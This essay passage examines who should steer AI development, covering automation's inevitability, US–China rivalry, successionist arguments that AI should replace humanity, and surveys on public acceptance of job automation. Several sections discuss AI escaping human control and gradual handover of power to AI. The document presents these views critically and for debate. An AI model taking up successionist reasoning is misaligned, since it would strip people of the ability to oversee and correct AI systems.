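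For people alive now, a delay may be most of what matters. A 40-year-old accountant who keeps her job until she retires has little reason to care that AI does all accounting ten years later. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology. They also want to speed up full automation. That makes sense only if people can affect its speed, which is part of the direction of research.

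The founders have reasons for wanting it sooner, including medical cures that could extend billions of lives. In Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, Barnett says that society's greater wealth would outweigh the harm of job losses. The founders could put these reasons to voters. They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers.

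Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both Nobel laureates in economics, argue that even technologies that did spread were not inevitable. The central claim of their book *Power and Progress*, quoted in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Simon Johnson about Technology and Prosperity*, is that whether technology brings widespread prosperity "is an economic, social, and political choice". They argue that companies sometimes replace workers for very little gain in productivity. A self-checkout till, for example, replaces a cashier mainly by having the customer do the scanning. When the gain is that small, a modest change in taxes or bargaining power could lead a company to keep its workers.

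The book is less convincing when it treats everything as a choice. In a review, Sarewitz (2024) cites its repeated claim that none of this was inevitable, which it makes about canals dug by forced labourers and the impoverishment of the English countryside. Even if an outcome was avoidable in principle, the people who wanted to avoid it may not have had the power to do so.

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) presents a model in which an innovation is better for workers if it complements their labour, if the workers it affects are relatively poor, and if labour receives a large share of the income from the goods involved. Korinek's essay suggests lowering taxes on labour, because these taxes currently encourage companies to replace people with machines. It also suggests that public funders consider how AI research is likely to affect workers, and that employees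 have a voice in which technologies their companies adopt.

In this model, the benefits of steering rise at first as technology makes labour less valuable. Past a threshold they fall, and governments do better to redistribute income. Korinek thinks AI may eventually do virtually all paid work for less than it costs to keep a person alive. Mechanize predicts something similar, but Korinek wants to use the time before then to set up other ways of sharing income. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects more generally to the founders' argument, saying that humanity may become better at acting together.

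### Competition with China

Even if restraint is possible, it may be a mistake for any one country. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump answered a day later that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). By November he was open to guardrails, as long as they didn't let China pull well ahead of the United States. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he told CBS, as quoted in Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. If he is right, Americans would have to live with superintelligence even if their own government banned it, and another government would set the terms.

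Whether it pays to race depends on how dangerous the technology is. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two countries each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building costs 1 unit. If either country builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. If they survive and only one of them has built, it takes 10 units from the other. With a 50% chance of disaster, a country can expect these payoffs:

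| | The other country refrains | The other country builds |
|---|---|---|
| It refrains | 0 | −10 |
| It builds | −1 | −6 |

A country that builds alone expects to lose 1 unit, because its even chances of gaining 10 and losing 10 cancel out and building uses up 1. Each country does best by copying the other, whereas Ana's best choice didn't depend on what other translators did. Without a risk of disaster, building would always be better, which is the race Trump describes. With these payoffs, neither country gains by breaking mutual restraint once the chance of disaster passes 45%.

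That is higher than the 5–10% chance of AI destroying humanity given by the typical AI researcher in the survey Grace cites. But the game treats extinction as no worse than losing the race, and Grace says she made the numbers up. If a disaster left each country 1,000 units worse off, mutual restraint would be stable at any risk above about 0.9%. A country that expected its rival to build would still want to build unless the risk was above 90%. Between those two levels, each country's choice depends on what it believes the other will do, so an agreement that both could verify would be very valuable.

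Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, hopes that Chinese researchers will reach the same conclusion as American researchers and that the two countries will slow down together. The two governments have agreed on much less. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi Jinping set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue in September 2026. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

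In November, Trump and Xi went a little further. The US Treasury secretary said neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

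None of these agreements restricts which AI systems a company may develop. Even the incident channel raises difficulties. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, adds that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to keep going. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Grace is more hopeful, because many countries have held back, without any explicit agreement, from cloning people. But a country might gain an advantage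 from secretly building superintelligence sooner than from secretly cloning people, which would take decades.

Rivalry is a serious reason for one country not to stop AI research alone, but it's a strange reason to leave the research to companies. If AI will decide which country dominates, governments have every reason to control it. The United States already restricts which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Voters or legislators who worry about losing the race could also make limits take effect only if China accepts similar ones.

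### Whether voters can judge

Polanyi thought that discovery requires a mind immersed in its pursuit, and that the general public can't take part in the intellectual life that produces it. Similarly, a voter who doesn't know how companies train a language model may be unable to tell a dangerous AI experiment from a harmless one, and may support a ban on the wrong thing. Elections give her little reason to find out, because a single vote almost never changes the result.

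Surveys can measure how much people know about AI, but ignorance of the details wouldn't settle whether the public should have a say. Voters elect the governments that decide on wars and nuclear power stations, and leave the engineering to specialists. The decision about superintelligence involves technical questions, such as how likely a system is to escape human control, and a choice about which risks are worth taking. A computer scientist has no special authority on whether a cure for cancer would justify a 5% chance of catastrophe.

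Specialists also have less of an advantage than usual on superintelligence. Grace mentions the objection that regulators are ignorant about advanced AI, and replies that everyone is, partly because it doesn't exist yet. AI has improved enormously since she wrote that in 2022, but nobody has operated a superintelligent system. Many of the people best placed to forecast what one would do work for frontier labs, and some own shares in the companies whose plans they would be judging. A legislature can hire its own experts, as governments do to approve drugs and aircraft, but it would need people with no financial stake in the decision.

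## The case for AI as humanity's successor

People debating who should steer AI research mostly assume that AI should serve humanity. Successionists, who would accept or even welcome AI taking humanity's place, question that assumption. A *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls successionism a niche position in the AI world, though it has influential believers.

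### From *Mind Children* to the worthy successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of this case in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people inherit culture as well as genes, that they store more and more of that culture in libraries and computers, and that machines do more of the work of maintaining it every year. He predicted that once machines can repair, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture will no longer need human bodies, and humanity will be "usurped by its own artificial progeny". But in a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University quotes, he called the robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults.

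Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error), holds a similar view. At a Toronto conference in 2023, he said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He suggested treating some AI systems, though not self-driving cars, more like citizens than tools. He thought these systems might one day be our successors and that people shouldn't resist their rise.

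Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly goes at least as far. Max Tegmark, who now campaigns against superintelligence, recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and thought it would be wrong to restrain it. This is an opponent's memory of a conversation, so it's weaker evidence of Page's view than Page's own writing would be.

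Daniel Faggella is more selective about which AIs should succeed humanity. He hosts an interview series about what would make an AI a "worthy successor". One guest was the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. Rees's condition appears in the title of his episode, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside" (Faggella's *Martin Rees*).

### Will happen, may happen, should happen

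Successionists often conflate three claims: that AI will replace humanity, that allowing this would be permissible, and that the result would be good.

Sutton's case for the first has four steps, which he gave in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
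3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

The first step is true, but countries have held back from cloning people even without a world government. The fourth is a loose generalisation, since the cleverest people rarely run countries. Sutton also defines succession fairly broadly, to include a future run by AI-enhanced people.

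He accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, so he needs a separate argument for welcoming it. He describes the history of the universe in four stages: dust became stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to things it designs. He argues that parents can make an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, whereas engineers will understand the minds they build and can improve them. He thinks people should be proud of this. But a later stage isn't necessarily a better one, and Patel points out that today's AI developers don't fully understand what they are making.

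The second and third claims are also independent of each other. Every couple is entitled to have no children, but if all couples made that choice, humanity would end, which could be a terrible loss even though nobody had done wrong. Conversely, a surgeon who kills one patient and uses the organs to save five others may leave the world better off, but has no right to do it. A successionist who showed that an AI civilisation would be better than ours would still have to show that somebody was entitled to bring it about.

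### Minds and species

The strongest argument that replacement would be good goes roughly like this:

1. What matters is minds, and what they experience and achieve. Their species doesn't matter in itself.
2. AI could have better experiences than people, and more of them, and could achieve more.
3. A world with more of what matters is a better world.
4. So replacing humanity with AI could be an improvement.

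Much of the first premise is hard to deny. If a friendly alien burned its hand, its pain would be bad for the same reason a person's is. A commenter on *Alignment and Succession* (2026) also points out that if what makes people special is intelligence, kindness or a capacity for joy, something else could have more of it.

One reply is that people owe humanity loyalty, whatever its qualities. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* imagines chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The chimps lose something that they didn't lose when some of their ancestors evolved into humans, even if the llamas are happier than chimps ever were. A mother who puts her own daughter first doesn't think other children's pain matters less, and she wouldn't swap her daughter for a more gifted child. Similarly, someone can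 agree that species makes no difference to how much pain matters and still want humanity's future to belong to its own descendants.

The economist Robin Hanson replies that AIs are our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026) he argues that Darwinian selection works on anything that causes similar things to exist later, and that DNA is only one way of doing this. Human evolution has long been mostly cultural, and AI is inheriting nearly all the culture it can. Hanson accepts that a novel is also its author's descendant, and that so are pebbles that someone kicks into other pebbles, though not very valuable ones. His meaning is much broader than the one that matters to most parents. Even kinship wouldn't settle whether AI should succeed us, since, as Patel observes, the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of them.

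The second premise depends on whether AI would have experiences. Moravec saw the beginnings of awareness in the way robots model the world, and expected this to grow into consciousness comparable with ours. But a thermostat that models a room's temperature presumably feels nothing, and researchers have no agreed test for whether a system has feelings. A successor that felt nothing could still build and discover a great deal, but there would be no one to enjoy it.

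Asking an AI whether it is conscious wouldn't help much, because either answer could have causes unrelated to whether it is true. Jan Kulveit, the AI researcher who objected to Mechanize's claim that full automation is inevitable, describes two opposite pressures in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can attract attention and protection from their users, so these personas tend to spread. But companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious.

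A successionist could respond to the doubt about AI consciousness by appealing to expected value. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI civilisation would be conscious, and that if it were, it would contain ten times as much happiness as a human one. Its expected happiness is 0.2 × 10, or twice humanity's. Anyone who maximises expected happiness should then let AI replace humanity, despite an 80% chance of a universe in which nobody feels anything. Many people will take this as a reason not to decide by maximising expected happiness.

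Even someone who accepts the first three premises can avoid the conclusion, because AI minds could exist alongside people. A 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought suggests a deal in which current human values govern the region of space around us, while AI fills distant regions with whatever is most valuable. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so AI would give up about one hundred-billionth of the galaxy if it left humanity the Sun and its planets. The argument may support letting AI spread, but it gives hardly any reason to remove existing people.

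### Christiano's test

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes AI's moral claims seriously but wouldn't hand control to just any AI. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), he asks which unaligned AIs, meaning ones that don't want what people want, would make good successors. He counts an AI as a good successor if he would rather put it in charge than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of human extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and a future with aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor's future must be worth more than the gamble's 0.9.

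He guesses that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25% of the value that humanity loses by failing to align it. An AI that nobody had vetted would therefore fall far short of his test. He is very unsure of the 25% estimate, and says more thought could lower it to zero or raise it above 90%.

Christiano writes that many people feel they should be happy for our AI descendants whatever those AIs do, because they compare them to children. He thinks comparing them to companies would be just as accurate, and imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that people undervalue unaligned AI because they picture a machine obsessed with making paperclips. Christiano's example is harder to dismiss as a caricature, since companies like PepsiCo exist.

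He also distinguishes between an AI whose welfare matters and an AI that would use power well. People who campaign against cruelty to AI may assume that the first kind is also the second, but this doesn't follow, since a tyrant can suffer too. The confusion could become dangerous if companies design AI to seem sympathetic, because anyone who doubted its intentions would look like a monster.

Christiano does think some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his main example, which he calls completely insane, humans simulate the evolution of an alien civilisation and secretly test whether it would hand its own world to strangers rather than risk extinction. If it would, humans hand over theirs. If every kind civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds with one another, and selfish ones would gain nothing. If only a tenth of civilisations were kind enough, the search would take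 about ten attempts. Nobody could build AI this way in practice, but the example shows how much he would want to know about a successor before handing over the world.

Even then he would strongly prefer aligned AI, because people who step aside now can't change their minds later. If they keep control, they can still step aside in a thousand years, after they have learned more about consciousness and about what they value.

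### Killed, outcompeted or merged

So far "replacement" has covered very different events, the worst of which is violent replacement. At Sutton's Toronto session, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That seems too generous to humans, who have wiped out many other species, often without meaning to. In any case, killing eight billion people would be wrong however unlikely it is, and Sutton wants peaceful coexistence.

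AI could also replace people gradually, without violence. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), by Dean Ball of OpenAI, describes how this could happen, though Ball doesn't favour it. If AI runs a company better than people do, even people using AI, managers who stay involved only slow it down. Competition then pushes company after company to hand over control, and the economy may end up serving machines more than people. Nobody decides on this outcome, though each manager chooses freely, much as Ana the translator chose her AI tool. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), thinks this pressure is already real. In roon's view, it's easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but the organisations that succeed are the ones that hand more over to AI.

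Prohibitions on killing and theft don't apply to this route. Wiblin suggests in an interview with the researcher David Duvenaud that human ownership might offer some protection, because the profits of AI companies would still go to people. But that protection depends on governments enforcing property rights, and Lazar and Pascal warn that officials may hand over their work to AI too.

People could also give AI control without wanting it to replace them. Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover* (2026) calls this "handoverism" and distinguishes it from true successionism, in which AI kills people or overrides their interests. If robots become better than people at collecting refuse, and later at legislating, people might let them do both jobs because it serves human interests. Such a handover fails if the AI turns out not to share those interests, and by then people may be unable to take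 back control.

In the third route, people merge with the machines. Sam Altman wrote in 2017 that humanity could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" or find a way to merge with it, according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. A bootloader is a starter program that is no longer needed once the main system is running. In 2026 Altman said OpenAI wanted tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them". Loyalty to humanity is a weaker objection here, because the successors would begin as us. The Nation's article instead questions who could afford to merge, and argues that minds without bodies, able to share memories at will, would be a new species. Someone who copied her brain to a computer might also die and leave behind a program that remembered being her.

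### Giving away other people's future

A billionaire may upload his own mind, but that doesn't settle whether he may help build something that displaces everyone else. Kulveit writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He cites no survey for this. He adds that people alive today have no right to make an extinction-level decision for everyone who might come after them.

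One reply is that ordinary people don't control the future anyway. Sutton says most of humanity has no influence over who controls atom bombs, and that even as a citizen he often feels nobody controls the state. Even if this is true, it's an odd reason to take away what influence people have. He also says it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. But building humanity's replacement also imposes a future on others, and on a far larger scale than declining to build it.

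Sutton would like change to be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". If change is voluntary, people must be able to refuse it, so succession is not inevitable. Letting individuals keep living as they do now would not resolve this conflict, because that freedom wouldn't be worth much in an economy run by and for machines.

A cleverer answer supposes that AI replaces humanity gradually. If people have fewer and fewer children until humanity dies out, the people who would have been born never exist, so nobody has wronged them. But by the same reasoning, a digital mind that nobody builds isn't wronged either, so humanity would wrong no one by refusing to be replaced. Only the interests of people alive now remain to be weighed, and many of them want grandchildren.

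The successionist's best answer is to make humanity's consent a condition. If humanity one day discussed the question for centuries and freely decided to step aside, it would be hard to call that wrong. Kulveit accepts that a wiser humanity might want some kind of handover, but he objects that successionists defend this modest claim when challenged and otherwise talk as if the succession we'd get by default would be good.

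### Why the view spreads

Kulveit mainly discusses why people come to believe in successionism, whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete and dread extinction. Successionism relieves these feelings because it lets them see themselves as heroes on the right side of history whose work will end well. It combines ideas that are already popular, such as disgust at human cruelty and the belief that progress can't be stopped.

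This explanation is plausible, but it can't show that successionism is false. A doctor might believe in handwashing because it makes him feel superior to his colleagues, but handwashing would still prevent infections. The other side's beliefs can be explained in the same way. A commenter on Kulveit's essay mentions the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy believing in AI catastrophe because it gives them a sense of secret, important knowledge.

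Kulveit replies that successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he describes. He concludes that something other than good reasoning probably explains its spread. This is a fair reason to give little weight to the fact that some brilliant engineers believe it, but he hasn't tested the explanation. One test would be to compare people who build AI with people who understand it equally well but have no stake in it. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be more common among the builders.

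## Whether the public accepts AI doing human jobs

Most people can imagine losing a job to AI, even though few have thought much about AI succeeding humanity, and pollsters have asked about jobs far more often. They usually ask what people expect to happen. The few studies of what people would accept have found surprisingly different results.

### Most Americans expect fewer jobs

Three of the American surveys that Roser gathered also covered employment. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Pew Research Center (2026) all report that most adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Each majority has grown since the pollster last asked.

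| Survey | Period in the question | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | Previous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, March | None given | 70% | 56% (2025) |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | 10 years | 79% | 73% (2025) |
| Pew Research Center, June | 20 years | 71% | 64% (2024) |

Oddly, more people expect losses within 10 years than within 20. One likely reason is that Pew let respondents say they weren't sure, and 14% did. Of those who gave a view, about 83% expected fewer jobs. Only 5% told Pew that AI would lead to more jobs, and 7% told Quinnipiac the same.

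Pessimism has grown especially fast among young adults. According to Gallup, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expect fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year, while the share who expect more fell from 14% to 5%. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of people born between 1997 and 2008 expected fewer opportunities, compared with 57% of those born before 1946. White-collar and blue-collar workers gave almost identical answers.

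Far fewer people fear for their own jobs. Quinnipiac University found that 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor there, suggests that people are more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. She may be right, but the two answers are also compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, the people predicting a tougher market would be right, and nine workers in ten would still keep their jobs.

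Some workers expect to benefit from AI. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that more workers thought AI would make their job easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Higher earners were more optimistic. Semafor's *AI exacerbates ‘class divide,’ progressive poll shows* describes a poll by Ipsos and Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal group, in which about 40% of people earning at least $100,000 expected AI to improve their job, compared with 19% of those earning under $50,000.

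Most Americans also evidently think that replacing workers is one of AI companies' aims, despite what Altman and Zuckerberg say about helping people rather than replacing them. When CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies were trying to encourage, 78% said replacing human workers and 68% said making people's tasks easier, so at least 46% must have said both.

There is less evidence from other countries. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. In Britain, negative views of AI's effect on jobs outnumbered positive ones by 36 percentage points, and only 14% of people expected the economic effects to benefit ordinary citizens. Danes were the least afraid for their own jobs, and their positive expectations for the economy as a whole outnumbered negative ones by 24 points. Denmark makes it easy to fire people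 but supports them generously while they look for work, which may partly explain these results.

In India, 27% of respondents named automation by AI as the greatest threat to their careers over the next decade. Jacobs recruited them online and 77% had degrees, so the result is weak evidence about the whole country. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes enthusiasm as the dominant reaction in emerging economies and alarm in advanced ones. Pessimism about jobs isn't unique to Americans, but it isn't universal in rich countries either, as Denmark shows.

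### What the Harvard study asked

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans which jobs AI should do. The public would let AI take over 30% of occupations today, and 58% if AI did the work better and more cheaply than people, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026), in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, explain how Friis and Riley arrived at these figures. The sample consisted of 2,357 US adults, and the list of 940 occupations came from O*NET, a US government database. Each person rated 10 occupations chosen at random, for a total of 23,570 ratings. For every occupation, respondents read the official title and a standard description, then answered in two stages:

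1. Given what AI can do now, should it help workers with the core tasks of this job (augmentation)? Should it fully automate those tasks?
2. Now imagine that AI outperforms people at the core tasks and costs much less. What should it do then?

Friis and Riley counted an occupation as supported if a majority of the people who rated it were in favour of automating it. By that rule, 282 of the 940 occupations (30%) had majority support under present conditions, and about 548 (58%) had it in the imagined future. These percentages are shares of occupations, not of Americans who favour automation. Each occupation counts equally, whether 51% or 95% of its raters would automate it and however many people work in it, so cashiers, of whom there are millions, count the same as biostatisticians.

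AI that assists human workers is much less controversial than AI that replaces them. The Poznań University of Economics and Business paper *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* puts support for AI as an assistive tool at 94–96%. The paper describes this as a share of respondents, although its other headline figures are shares of occupations.

Friis and Riley interpret the jump from 30% to 58% as evidence that most objections are about performance. Someone who objects to AI planning bus routes because he thinks it would do the job badly has no reason to object once it does the job well. Other objections are matters of principle, and better software won't remove them.

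To identify these, Friis and Riley built a scale of moral repugnance, meaning the belief that using AI in a job is wrong however well it performs. Respondents rated seven statements about each occupation, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines" and one about feeling betrayed on discovering that AI was involved. The average of the seven answers gives a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

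Friis and Riley then averaged the scores for each occupation and estimated a 95% confidence interval by resampling the ratings many times. If the whole interval was above 4, they classed automation of that job as repugnant. If the whole interval was below 4 they classed it as permissible, and if it included 4 they called the public ambivalent. About 12% of occupations, or roughly 113, came out as repugnant. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the scores at both extremes:

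| Highest scores | | Lowest scores | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The Harvard Business School AI Institute says the off-limits jobs share elements of caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership. Athletes don't fit that description well. A better explanation might be that in all these jobs, people care partly about who does the work. People still watch sprinting even though a motorcycle can beat any sprinter over 100 metres. Transport planning is different because passengers only care that the bus arrives.

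Friis and Riley think AI may become able to do the work of school psychologists and fraud examiners while the public still opposes its use in those jobs, whereas people already accept more automation of cashiers' and conveyor operators' work than AI can do. The occupations that people want to keep for humans tend to pay more, and they employ disproportionate numbers of white people and women. If public opinion decided which jobs AI could take, inequality between men and women would fall somewhat, but economic and racial inequality would get worse.

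### How much weight the 58% can bear

The survey collected 23,570 ratings across 940 occupations, so only about 25 people rated each one, which is very few for judging whether a majority favours automating it. Suppose that, for each occupation, exactly 45% of Americans favoured automation. A majority would still be in favour in about 31% of random groups of 25, so the survey would show majority support for automating about 31% of occupations when none actually had it.

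Real opinion varies widely from job to job, so the error is probably much smaller than this. The error also tends to pull both headline figures towards 50%, so the true rise from the first scenario to the second may be larger than 28 points. But the published margins of about 3 points either way reflect only the number of occupations, not the uncertainty about each one. The result for any single job near the middle of the list is weak evidence of public opinion about that job.

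The 12% is more likely to be too low than too high. If scores for an occupation had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 25 raters would have to give it an average of about 4.6 for the whole confidence interval to be above the midpoint. With more raters, some of the jobs in the ambivalent group would presumably turn out to be repugnant, and others permissible.

A bigger problem for the performance interpretation is that the second scenario makes AI both better and cheaper, so a respondent who changes her mind might be impressed by the quality or might just want lower prices. The scenario is also hard to believe. Gallup found in 2026 that Americans still think AI does worse than people at every task it has tracked since 2023, including driving and giving medical advice. People may think differently about a real machine than about one they were asked to imagine.

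People can approve of automating a job and still prefer to keep a human involved. Friis and Riley asked about automation and augmentation separately, so respondents could support both. When Quinnipiac University made people choose who should read their medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human, 81% wanted both, 14% only the human, and 3% only the AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants chose complete automation in 11.1% of responses about work and 10.4% of those about medicine, although 61.9% of them had a positive view of AI. Most people who tell Friis and Riley that AI should replace transport planners have never met one, whereas these participants were choosing for themselves.

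People may also welcome AI for parts of a job but dislike automating the whole job. Downes and colleagues interviewed academics and communications staff about how they use AI. One lecturer was happy to have it pick out key points for a lecture but wouldn't let it write the lecture, because it would no longer be her contribution. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) similarly found that US workers want AI to take over certain tasks, largely to free time for more valuable work.

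Across two studies, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most people didn't oppose using AI, but that most of those who did would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. This is compatible with the Harvard result. For example, if 40% of people favour automating a job, 35% are wary and 25% are firmly against it, better AI could win over the wary and raise support to 75% without changing any firm opponent's mind. Reporting only whether a majority supports automating a job leaves those opponents out.

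### Accepting each loss and rejecting the total

Even if the 58% is accurate, Americans might not accept AI taking 58% of occupations, because each survey question is about one job and a respondent can reasonably assume that the rest of the economy stays as it is.

Leila lives in a country with 100 occupations, each of which employs 1,000 people at $50,000 a year. When AI takes over an occupation, employers stop paying $50 million in wages. The country's 100,000 people get $30 million of this through lower prices, or $300 each, and the AI companies get the other $20 million. Employers elsewhere have room for 5,000 displaced workers in total. Once those places are filled, every automated job leaves one more person permanently out of work, and Leila is as likely as anyone to be that person.

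| Occupations automated | Leila's savings | Her chance of ending up out of work | Her expected loss of pay | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | 0% | $0 | +$300 |
| 5 | $1,500 | 0% | $0 | +$1,500 |
| 12 | $3,600 | 7% | $3,500 | +$100 |
| 13 | $3,900 | 8% | $4,000 | −$100 |
| 58 | $17,400 | 53% | $26,500 | −$9,100 |

If a pollster asks Leila about each of the 100 occupations separately, she should say yes to automating each one, because automating any one of them would make her $300 better off. Yet she should vote against a plan to automate 13. Her answers are consistent, since each yes assumed that the other 99 occupations would not be automated. If everyone in the country reasoned as she does, a survey would find majority support for automating each occupation on its own, but everyone would vote against automating 13 of them in a referendum.

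Some evidence suggests that real people think this way. In 2017, Pew Research Center found that 58% of Americans wanted limits on the number of jobs that businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. Friis and Riley's second scenario sets nearly the same condition, but Pew asked about the total number of jobs replaced. In the same survey, 85% favoured restricting robots to dangerous or unhealthy work (Fortune, 2017). Such a rule would protect cashiers and file clerks, whom Friis and Riley's respondents were quite willing to replace.

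This comparison has weaknesses, because eight years separate the two surveys and some people will agree to almost any restriction that sounds protective. But other polls also find little enthusiasm for automating everything. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine AI and robots doing almost all paid work. Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, reported the results in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Young people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their interests, but even among them fewer than 30% did.

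Blue Rose works for Democrats. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, points out that a later Blue Rose report on AI ended by identifying the messages that most increased support for the party. These ties are a good reason to read the firm's questions closely, but less of a reason to dismiss its finding about paid work, which Ramamurti says varied only a bit by age and between 2024 voters and nonvoters.

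The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, surveyed over 1,000 people in 60 countries. Time (2026) reports that 40% thought their own job was likely to be automated within 10 years, but only 21% thought it should be. The survey averaged fewer than 20 people per country, so it can't show what people in any particular country think. Comparing the two results is still useful because the same people answered both questions.

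The Harvard survey covers almost none of this personal side. Each respondent rated 10 occupations, with about a 1% chance that her own was among them. The scenarios didn't specify what would happen to the incomes of the people replaced, how many other jobs would disappear in the same year, or who would receive the savings. Researchers could fill much of this gap fairly cheaply by repeating the survey and telling a random half of the respondents that every occupation with majority support will be automated within five years. They could then see how many of the 548 keep their majorities.

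### Whether a guaranteed income would change people's minds

Leila turns against automation because she might lose her pay, so the obvious remedy is to replace it. In her country, automating 58 occupations would put 53,000 people out of work. Paying each of them $50,000 a year would cost $2.65 billion annually, while employers would save $2.9 billion in wages. The government could compensate everyone only if it collected nearly all of those savings from customers and AI companies, and if the AI cost very little to run.

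Jacobs asked workers whether they would quit their job for a guaranteed income worth 60% of their current salary, while keeping benefits such as healthcare and pensions. Those who refused got higher offers, in steps of 10 percentage points up to 120%. Slightly more than half accepted at 80% or less, and about 75% accepted at full pay or less, but 20% refused even 120%. Low earners refused about as often as high earners, which goes against the idea that only people with interesting, well-paid careers care about work for its own sake.

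For about a quarter of workers, then, a guarantee of their full salary would not make up for losing their job. Many of them value something else about the job. Jacobs classified workers by what mattered most to them about working. A third put purpose, learning or contributing to society first, 23% put the company of others first, and 17% put status first. Only 26% worked mainly for pay and benefits. Among those who worked for a sense of purpose, 23% refused every offer, compared with 14% of those who worked for money. Some people may have refused because they expect a big pay rise, but workers under 30, who have the most raises ahead of them, accepted the lowest offers on average.

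The 75% is weaker evidence of consent to automation than it looks. Jacobs, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, asked people about voluntarily leaving one job while the rest of the labour market carried on. Many planned to return to work. Of the workers who cared most about status, 55% said they would use a guaranteed income to find another job, start a business or do similar work. An economy in which AI did nearly everything would remove that option. Choosing to leave is also different from being made redundant, and some people who would happily resign on full pay would be angry if they were laid off with the same income.

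People lean towards guaranteed work over guaranteed income when they have to choose. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 52% preferred a society with guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one with guaranteed income, according to Time. Ramamurti reports the same preference among Americans overall, although people who voted for the Democrat in both 2020 and 2024 leaned towards income.

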